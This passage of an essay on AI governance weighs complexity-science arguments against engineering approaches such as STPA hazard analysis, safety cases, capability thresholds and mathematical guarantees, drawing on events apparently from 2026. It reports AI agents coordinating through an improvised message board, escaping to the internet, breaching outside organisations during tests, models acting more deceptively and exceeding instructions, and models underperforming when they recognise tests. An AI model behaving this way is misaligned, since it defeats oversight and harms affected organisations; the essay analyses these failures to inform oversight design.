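Taking a product off the market also breaks the condition, because it stops the harm whatever the fault was. The agency doesn't need a separate response for every fault, though customers lose the product's benefits too. Withdrawal doesn't work for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

It is also unclear what to count outside a table or a clock. Two AI failures might be one disturbance or two, depending on who describes them. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions "more art than science", which seems fair. An agency can use the law to notice that it has one response for a dozen different problems, but not to work out how many inspectors to hire.

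### When corrections come too late

Principia Cybernetica Web also gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, moving about more or moving about less, which it can repeat many times. Similarly, a controller who can only leave the clock hand alone or move it by one hour can reach 12 o'clock from anywhere if she gets eleven turns before the next disturbance. Speed can therefore make up for a lack of variety, and a slow controller lacks this advantage.

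Suppose an AI problem doubles every four months and an agency reviews its rules once a year. The problem doubles three times between reviews, so it grows eightfold, and each review has to remove seven eighths of it merely to hold it level. In general, the share to remove is

1 − 2^(−T/D),

where T is the time between reviews and D is the doubling time.

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Share each review must remove |
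|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 16 per cent |
| 4 months | 2 times | 50 per cent |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 65 per cent |
| 1 year | 8 times | 87.5 per cent |
| 2 years | 64 times | 98.4 per cent |

If cases grow eightfold between yearly reviews, an agency that removes 80 per cent of them at each review falls further behind every year. Starting from 100 cases a month, it faces 800 at the first review and cuts them to 160, then faces 1,280 at the second and cuts them to 256. Removing seven eighths would bring the level back to 100 after each review, but people would still be exposed, on average over the year, to more than three times the level the agency reports at that point.

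Delay can also turn a good correction into a harmful one. Suppose a controller slightly overcorrects, with k at 1.2, and nothing else disturbs the system. If her readings are fresh, a gap of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. If each reading is one period old, the gap follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 × e(t−1),

and after two periods at 10 it runs −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, with ever wider swings. She can avoid this by correcting more gently. But if the problem also doubles every period, no fixed k works, because any correction strong enough to stop the growth also causes widening swings. She would have to estimate how far things have moved since her last reading, which is a forecast. Feedback can replace prediction only if it is fast compared with the problem.

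Slow adaptive oversight can thus fail just as planned control does. Chin and colleagues compare it to a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, and to a guard who passes a door every three minutes, leaving an intruder two and a half minutes alone with it. They also think AI has widened the lag between technology and regulation. But AI's abilities and its harms can grow at different rates, so an agency would have to measure how fast a particular harm grows before it could set the interval between reviews.

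### Steering a network from a few points

Regulators can rarely act on every firm or every AI agent, so they have to influence most of them indirectly. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, calculated how many parts of a network a controller must act on to steer all of it. They call a network controllable if some choice of signals can take it from any state to any other in finite time, and they assume that it changes according to

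dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of the N nodes, A records how strongly each node affects the others, B records which nodes the controller acts on, and u is the set of signals the controller sends. By the engineer Rudolf Kalman's test, the network is controllable if the matrix (B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B) has rank N. Roughly, this means the signals can push the network in N independent directions as they pass along the links.

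The strengths of the links are usually unknown, but Liu and colleagues found that, for almost all possible strengths, the pattern of links is enough to work out how many nodes need their own signal. They look for the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. Each node that no link in this set points to is a driver node, which needs its own signal. A chain of four nodes needs one driver, at the top. If one node points to three others, the set can include only one of the three links, so the network needs three drivers, much as a manager who sends the same order to three employees can't steer each of them separately.

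A controller would have to drive about 80 per cent of the nodes in the gene regulatory networks studied, but only two people in a network of 46 at a consulting firm. Sparse networks whose nodes had very uneven numbers of links were the hardest to control, and the nodes that had to be driven were mostly not the hubs. Hubs matter a great deal when someone attacks a network, but a regulator who supervised only the best-connected firms might not gain full control in this sense.

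A network that can be controlled in theory may be hard to control in practice. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, simulated networks that a single driver node could control according to Kalman's test. They calculated the control signals and counted a run as successful if the network ended within a millionth of a unit of its target. With few driver nodes, every run failed. The success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent once they drove about a fifth of the nodes. Below that point, rounding errors ruined the calculation, and greater numerical precision helped only a little. The paths to the target were also long. With 15 driver nodes in a network of 100, reaching a target a hundredth of a unit away took an average path of about 100,000 units. The conditions were favourable, since the simulated networks were linear, free of chance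 and completely known.

Control can also take too much energy. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that using the smallest possible set of driver nodes can require extraordinarily high energy. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) examines networks in which the energy needed grows without limit as they get larger. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) reports that the maximum energy falls exponentially as the number of driver nodes rises, if the controller drives a fixed share of the network.

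This criticism applies most strongly to planned control. Sun and Motter calculated the whole series of signals beforehand from the starting state and the target, and did not revise it during a run. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review of the field, says it is more practical and robust to use simple feedback that moves the system gradually towards one chosen state.

Regulators also want much less than the power to move society from any state to any other. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) calls control of an entire large network "typically neither feasible nor necessary" and studies how to steer a chosen part of it. An agency that wants to keep accidents below a limit needs even less control than that. These models also don't allow nodes to change their links in response to the controller, as firms might. So the share of driver nodes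 in a consulting firm or a cell doesn't indicate how many AI companies a regulator has to supervise.

### Knowledge that no planner holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner is limited more by missing knowledge than by computing power. An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge that a certain vessel will sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes daily and never appears in statistics. Hayek's solution was the price system. If a source of tin runs out, the price rises, and people everywhere use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

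A hospital may know that its night staff ignore an AI tool's warnings, while the agency that approved the tool does not. Revising the rules more often doesn't solve this, because an agency that adapts its rules sees no more of the ward than one that plans them in advance. Hayek's argument favours leaving many decisions to the people on the spot.

But control by many separate people also needs common rules. Tin buyers rely on enforceable contracts and standard weights. Hayek accepted this, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he had allowed for bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. Hospitals also can't learn from prices that a tool has failed at another hospital, so somebody has to require reports and decide what they must contain. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more freedom gives people more ways to deal with surprises but also more ways to work against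 one another. Scattered agents can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents pooled what they learned without central direction, including their false belief in a second check.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition is about whether people can still do what they want to do, while most writing on loss of control over AI is about whether people can restrain an AI system. A goal that would come about anyway doesn't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone who wins the lottery isn't in control either, because she couldn't do it reliably.

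They list four requirements for control, which can be illustrated with a delivery company. The company has to be able to set goals and change them, for instance by choosing another route when a road closes. It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. It needs requisite variety, which includes having enough trucks and reacting quickly enough. Finally, the goals of its parts have to be sufficiently aligned with its own. If it pays drivers a bonus for every barcode they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcel and keep it.

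Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control it is and which level of their goals we consider. A company that loses a truck can still deliver the parcels in another one. If the driver dies in a crash, he has lost all control, but his employer may have lost very little.

Chin and colleagues conclude from this that people can lose control because of AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence, and without any AI system gaining control. AI-generated evidence could overwhelm a court because it takes little effort to make and much more to check. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI handled two thirds of its customer service chats. It reduced its staff, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. In a trial that Chin and colleagues cite, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning.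 These people solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant.

By this definition, even a broken thermostat is a loss of control, so a weak AI system can cause one too. Chin and colleagues say that such losses have long been possible. This gives officials a reason to look for failures that are already happening, such as an agency that has cut the staff who could do its work without AI. The argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who fears a loss that nobody could reverse.

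The framework is hard to test as it stands because Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal define "plausible" and "reliable". Some goals are precise enough to test, such as keeping a computer system running 95 per cent of the time, which allows 36 hours of failure in a 30-day month. But a government that misses its target for AI accidents could still call the target plausible, or replace it with an easier one and claim that changing goals is part of being in control.

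The four requirements also overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. They explain the Challenger disaster as a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the cold, and as misalignment, because the aims of launching quickly and launching safely conflicted. They also cite it as an example of bad decision-making in the control loop. If an analyst can always find at least one unmet requirement after a failure, no failure can show that the list is incomplete. The case studies don't test whether the list is complete, because Chin and colleagues selected them to illustrate the requirements.

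Researchers could still test the framework by setting the terms in advance. Each agency in a group would write down a goal, a deadline and what would count as success. Before anyone knew the results, two teams would separately score every agency on the four requirements. If the teams disagreed widely, the requirements would be too vague to use. If they agreed but their scores predicted success no better than the agencies' past records, the framework would add nothing. The speed of the control loop would be easiest to score, since a review interval and a doubling time are both numbers.

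## The case for treating AI oversight as engineering

According to premise 5, planned control needs separable parts, stable responses and forecasts. An engineer could object that many good plans work without them. A bridge designer works out the heaviest load the bridge can bear and posts a much lower limit, without forecasting which lorries will cross. Airliners are a harder case, because crews, software and air traffic controllers affect one another throughout a flight, pilots adapt to every new warning light, and nobody can forecast the next crash. Engineers still plan for safety by restricting what the aircraft may do, leaving margins for what they don't know, and deciding beforehand how to respond when a measurement passes a limit. If plans like these also work for AI, premise 5 is false, and the complexity argument fails even if its other premises are true.

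### How flying became safe

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than 5 ten years later, according to Boeing figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021 to 2025.

| Years | Fatal accidents per million flights | Who counted |
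|---|---|---|
| 1959 | More than 35 | Boeing |
| 1969 | Fewer than 5 | Boeing |
| 2012–2016 | 0.29 | IATA |
| 2021–2025 | 0.18 | IATA |

Boeing counts only jets and IATA includes turboprops, so the early and late figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is very large. At the 1959 rate, today's nearly 40 million flights a year would produce about 1,400 fatal accidents. There were eight in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

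Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent while departures grew by 22 per cent. Boeing left out the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025 because the official group that classifies accidents had not yet categorized it. Including it would raise the latest decade's total from 31 fatal accidents to 32.

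Design explains part of the improvement. According to Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, the newest generation of aircraft had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it sells these aircraft, and the airlines that can afford them may also train their pilots better. Regulators have to rely heavily on analysing a design before it enters service, because test flights cannot establish such a low rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new type has fewer than one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, its maker would need about 17 million flights without one, or five months of the whole world's flying.

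Feedback also explains part of aviation's safety record. The Flight Safety Foundation held the first formal course in accident investigation and created the first international system for reporting safety problems confidentially. Investigators' findings change designs and procedures for aircraft that have never crashed, which is why IATA worries that slow investigations are delaying improvements. The designers of the newest aircraft also knew how older ones had failed, so the Airbus comparison can't separate the effects of planning from those of feedback.

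Planning and feedback both failed in the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Regulators had approved the design, and they let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the first crash.

Aviation is therefore an example of plans that engineers revise after accidents, and it only partly supports either side of the dispute about AI. It counts against premise 5, because nobody needed to forecast particular crashes or treat the crew and the aircraft separately. But aviation had advantages that AI lacks. A crash kills several hundred people at worst, and everyone else can learn from it. Aircraft also change slowly. The cargo jet that crashed at Louisville in November 2025 was 34 years old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in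 September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October, so lessons about one model may be out of date before investigators finish writing them down.

### Accidents in which every part works

The complexity writers often equate engineering with part-by-part analysis. Some engineering does work this way, such as failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each of a machine's components could fail and what would follow. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different approach, called Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that STAMP treats safety as an emergent property of people, machines and institutions together. Leveson's followers therefore accept much of premise 2 but still plan for safety.

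A STAMP model is a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what information comes back to each controller. A controller may have a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, and *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) stresses that this picture can be wrong. The 737 MAX's software followed its specification, but its process model put the plane's nose higher than it really was. The operators at Three Mile Island had a wrong process model of the reactor when they cut its water supply.

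Leveson and John Thomas turned STAMP into a method for finding hazards before an accident, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which a laboratory could apply to a test of AI agents with a program that monitors them:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss here is damage to an outside company, and the hazard is an agent that reaches the internet when nobody can stop it.
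2. Draw the control structure. The monitor can stop an agent, and it sends alerts to an engineer who can stop the whole test.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. The monitor might fail to stop an escaped agent, stop it an hour late, or let it restart too soon. It might also stop so many harmless agents that staff turn it off.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and set constraints that prevent it. For example, the engineer might dismiss a correct alert because she believes the agents can't communicate.

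The example in step 4 resembles what happened before the Hugging Face incident. An analyst could have written down that example without predicting that agents would recruit one another, though it is much easier to think of now. Hindsight also affects the best evidence for the method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that an analysis at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but it already knew which defects had mattered when it made that judgement.

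*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to loss of control over AI and points out that control can be lost even when every AI system involved works exactly as its developers trained it. But analysts using STPA have to start from a list of losses. *From Silos to Systems* notes that engineers have mostly used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash, and that it needs adapting for AI. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no agreed point at which the loss occurs. The diagram can also go out of date, for example when agents improvise a message board and so add a connection that nobody drew. STPA doesn't require a system to have separable parts, but somebody has to keep checking that the diagram matches the system.

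### What three kinds of plan have to predict

Developers and researchers have proposed several engineering methods for AI, which differ in how much foresight they need.

| Method | What its users have to predict | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | That the system will behave in use as the evidence suggests | What it would do outside the stated use |
| Capability threshold | That tests will catch a dangerous ability in time, and that the chosen safeguards will be enough | When the ability will arrive |
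| Mathematical guarantee | How the system's actions can affect whatever it might harm | Why the system acts as it does |

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, ideally wants them to conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

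A developer might claim, for example, that its model can't help an amateur shut down a power grid. To support this, the developer would have to show that an amateur needs help with a certain step, that the model fails at this step, and that testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. A critic can then challenge each claim separately. The claim about the testers is the easiest to challenge, because a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

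The main objection to safety cases is that developers write their own and look for evidence that supports them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the beginning that the Nimrod was safe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* also cites Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because they would have to secure their systems well enough and deal with models that scheme against them.

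*Systematic Hazard Analysis* replies that even an imperfect case gains from a systematic search for hazards, because it gives a company better information than an unstructured search. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions. If OpenAI had needed evidence for the claim that its test agents were isolated, the message board its staff found in June 2026 would have refuted that claim. These benefits fall short of proof of safety. A weak case is useful as a list of assumptions to check, but it is dangerous if managers treat it as permission to proceed.

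### Capability thresholds

Most of the large AI companies' safety policies rely on thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compares also set conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short.

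OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company chooses which AI abilities to track. The risk from an ability must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition identifies errors that people can't safely learn from, which are the ones Wildavsky wanted society to anticipate.

A threshold needs a margin, because models improve between tests. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's capabilities index, a developer who tests every four months should set the threshold at least 5 points below the level it considers dangerous. That margin is too small if a particular ability rises much faster than the index, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026.

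The strongest argument against thresholds is that they cover only dangers someone has named and can measure. In April 2025 OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among the areas that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Persistent agents that got around their restrictions were a large part of the trouble in July 2026.

One answer is to set thresholds on general ability, so that nobody has to name the danger first. OpenAI proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, and it follows directly from the training loss:

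perplexity = e^loss.

A model that assigns equal probability to eight continuations has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better. Training loss is predictable enough for a developer to anticipate crossing a threshold, but it is a poor guide to particular abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code. The proposal removes the need to name each danger, but it relies on a measure less directly connected to harm.

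### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky systems provide guarantees at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system stays within the specification if the world model is right.

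A small version of this would work at a wastewater plant like the one that Kolt and colleagues worry about. An AI system controls a pump that fills a holding tank with untreated sewage. The world model is

h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t) − w(t),

where h is the amount in the tank, u is what the pump adds in an hour, and w is what drains out, which can't be negative. The specification is that h never exceeds 100. Engineers put a simple gate between the AI system and the pump, which blocks any u larger than 100 − h(t). If the tank starts at 100 or less, then

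h(t+1) ≤ h(t) + (100 − h(t)) = 100,

so the tank never overflows. The proof holds whatever the AI system asks for, so nobody has to understand the system or predict its requests.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the guarantee depends on a world model. Rain that runs straight into the tank would break the guarantee, because the world model doesn't include it. Nobody has a reliable world model for a city's traffic, let alone for everything a general-purpose model might influence. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to prove mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world.

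Supporters can reply that a world model may contain ranges instead of exact forecasts. The engineers could leave enough room in the tank for the largest storm they think possible. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that research could plausibly produce guaranteed systems that remain competitive with unguaranteed ones. The wastewater example works because all the sewage the AI system can add passes through one pump. A model that writes emails can do harm through whatever its readers do next, so there is no single point at which to block the harm. Guarantees therefore look most promising for AI systems that control physical equipment, and least promising for the open-ended agents that caused most of the concern in 2026.

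### How the plans met events in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the main commitment in its safety policy, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic changed its plan because of competition, which is a different problem from unpredictable models. OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise meaningfully.

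OpenAI's threshold for cyber abilities worked more as planned. On 7 August the company paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, because the model might have reached the Critical level, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. In September OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI needed a test and a rule, not a forecast of when this would happen, and it applied the rule before it was certain of the result. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its leaders can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

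Feedback played a larger part in the pauses in training. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should stop a suspected serious violation if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

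Even so, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported in October.

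On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, citing "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A leading developer thus accepts much of the complexity argument and concludes that more planning is needed.

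Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines don't cover how models are used after training, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. At about this time, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thinks carrying them out in full would be a huge improvement. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and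 again before its release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its promise to make such delays, so this one was voluntary. The delay is welcome, but competitors and regulators can't rely on it, because the company is free to change its mind. OpenAI complained on the same day that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

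Amodei wants legislation to solve this problem by blocking companies from training or releasing models beyond certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’* that he also proposes making a new frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build a more capable successor, and that he compares this wait to the control rod in a reactor. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, however fast the models could work. Like the gate on the pump, the rule limits a process that nobody can forecast. But it limits only the number of steps, and each step could still be large. Regulators would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

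These proposals rest on Amodei's belief that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. The events of 2026 don't settle this disagreement, because the plans dealt with models that people could still stop.

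### Were the misconfigured tests failures of planning?

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during cyber tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches by AI models during tests between July and September. Anthropic and Meta both blamed misconfigured tests.

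One way to classify such a failure is to ask whether it would have happened if everyone had followed the plan. If the right settings would have kept the models away from outside systems, the plan was sound and the companies carried it out badly. In that case, the failure doesn't support premise 5, because the companies could have checked the settings without a forecast or a theory of emergence.

A plan that works only if nobody makes a mistake is a poor plan. If staff set up 1,000 tests a year and get 99.5 per cent of them right, five will still have the wrong settings. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its Preparedness Framework, argues that laboratories should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an inevitable human error doesn't lead to disaster (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing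 to keep pace*). By this standard, the breaches were failures of design as well as execution. An investigator using STAMP would look beyond the "misconfiguration" and ask why no other control caught the wrong settings before a model acted on them.

OpenAI's account of six further incidents also includes both kinds of failure. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company blamed insufficient security controls and models that had advanced faster than it expected. Weak controls are an engineering fault that OpenAI could have corrected. It also failed to forecast how fast its models would advance, as premise 4 would suggest, although a larger safety margin might have made up for that error.

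A follower of Perrow has a better argument than either of these. Similar mistakes at several companies within a few months may mean that the tests have become too complicated for people to set up reliably, and every added safeguard brings more settings to get wrong. Companies could check this by counting wrong settings and escapes per 1,000 tests before and after they add a layer of protection. If escapes fell sharply while the rate of wrong settings stayed the same, the extra layer would be working as Robinson expects. If new layers caused as many escapes as they prevented, Perrow would be right, and the remaining engineering options would be to give the models less access or not to run the test.

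## Adaptive governance: what the complexity view recommends and how it has fared

An AI company doesn't need a theory of complexity to give its models less access. Writers who take the complexity view mostly advise governments, and they recommend quite different policies even though they share most of their premises.

In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, a peer-reviewed paper published in August 2025, Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators act earlier, revise their rules more readily and demand less evidence before they step in. In their example, an automated stock-trading tool that many firms use has a flaw. Manual checks might not reach so many firms in time, so regulators may need automated oversight despite its faults. Regulators may also have to tighten safety standards based on the interim results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find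 its weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on a decision that is good enough.

Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) propose in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that regulators build barriers before anyone finds a flaw. Two of the three work for the council that advises India's prime minister on the economy, though the council does not endorse the paper. Partitions between AI systems would stop a failure from spreading, as firebreaks do in a forest. People would be able to override AI systems that run critical infrastructure, and several authorised people would have to approve any high-risk action. Outside experts would audit core algorithms, and the law would specify in advance who is liable for a malfunction. A specialist regulator would keep a national register of algorithms.

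LaForge and colleagues favour a global observatory, a neutral scientific body that would assess AI risks, record incidents and identify the events that signal unacceptable danger. They also want rival governments to keep hotlines open, and countries to pay jointly for computing centres and training data that researchers and small firms could use, because the greatest risks may come from leaving AI research to a few companies. They would hold developers to account through disclosure, voluntary standards, public pressure and, above these, liability law. They oppose any blanket exemption from liability because court cases let judges work out the limits of liability as the technology changes.

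Howell (2024) reaches a more permissive conclusion in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, she asks for "regulatory humility" and wants regulators to let developers adjust their models while people are using them, but she proposes no specific rule.

The table applies the four proposals to the trading tool. Only Kolt and colleagues discuss this example, so the other rows are inferences from more general advice.

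| | Before anyone finds the flaw | At the first signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Collect test results and incident reports | Restrict the tool at every firm, on interim evidence |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Separate the tool from other systems and require a manual override | Use the override, investigate, and apply the liability rules |
| LaForge and colleagues | Require disclosure and track risks internationally | Share warnings between countries, and let courts decide who pays |
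| Howell | Admit that existing rules don't guarantee safety | Leave the developer room to fix the tool |

The Indian proposal requires the most work in advance. It rejects prediction, but a regulator who followed it would have to decide before the first incident where to put the partitions, who may use the overrides and who pays for each kind of malfunction.

### Partitions whatever the risk

Sanyal and colleagues think nobody can classify risks reliably in such an unpredictable system, so they want partitions between all AI systems, whatever risk each seems to pose. That way, nobody has to write a list of high-risk uses that will still be right in five years. But their proposal still requires some classification, because somebody has to decide which actions are "high-risk" enough to need several people's approval.

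They support their proposal with the example of financial markets, which regulators have managed for decades with audits, limits on borrowing and automatic trading halts. The evidence that halts calm a market is mixed, and a halt, which lasts only minutes, is much milder than a partition. Unlike financial markets, AI systems have no price that every regulator can watch. The paper's case against direct state control, which it associates with China, is even weaker because it depends on the contested claim that Covid-19 probably leaked from a laboratory.

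Mint's *CAS Regulations for AI*, a newspaper column from the following month, welcomes an expert regulator that can amend its rules quickly, but rejects most of the rest. Developers build AI products from shared components, so partitions between all of them would be virtually impossible now. A government could still isolate weapons or power grids, but it would have to build their AI systems from scratch and lose the benefit of existing work. The column doubts that anyone can hold one company responsible when users can link several services without writing code. It adds that people are too slow to supervise machines, and that insisting on explanations can reduce accuracy, whereas a patient may prefer a program that finds more tumours to one that can explain its results.

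The column is right about universal partitions, but the Hugging Face incident shows the value of narrower ones between agents that have no reason to communicate. The objection about responsibility is weaker, because a law can make the seller of the final product liable before anyone traces the exact cause, and leave the seller to recover the money from its suppliers. Whether people are too slow to intervene depends on the system. They can't intervene in a half-second fall in prices, but OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for more than two days before breaking in.

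### When early action pays

Kolt and colleagues argue for acting on limited evidence because the harm from delay can multiply, while the downsides of early action often only add up. They give no figures, though their argument depends heavily on them.

Suppose a possible threat would do 1 unit of harm now, and the harm doubles every month. Precautions cost 5 units a month and prevent all of it. After six months the harm has reached 64 and the precautions have cost 30, so they are worth it only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 30/64, or about 47 per cent. After twelve months the figures are 4,096 and 60, and a chance of about 1.5 per cent is enough. In general, precautions that cost c a month pay for themselves over t months if the probability is greater than

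c × t / 2^(t/D),

where D is the doubling time in months. The table shows how the necessary probability changes with D.

| Harm doubles every | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 47 per cent | 1.5 per cent | Less than 0.001 per cent |
| 2 months | Never worth it | 94 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| 4 months | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |

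In the bottom row, the precautions cost more than the harm even if the threat is certain. All three rows describe a threat that multiplies, so knowing that harm compounds isn't enough to decide whether to act. An official also needs the growth rate and the probability, and the theory of complex systems doesn't provide either. She may be able to estimate the growth rate from the first few months of cases, as epidemiologists do, but the probability is harder to estimate for a threat with no precedent.

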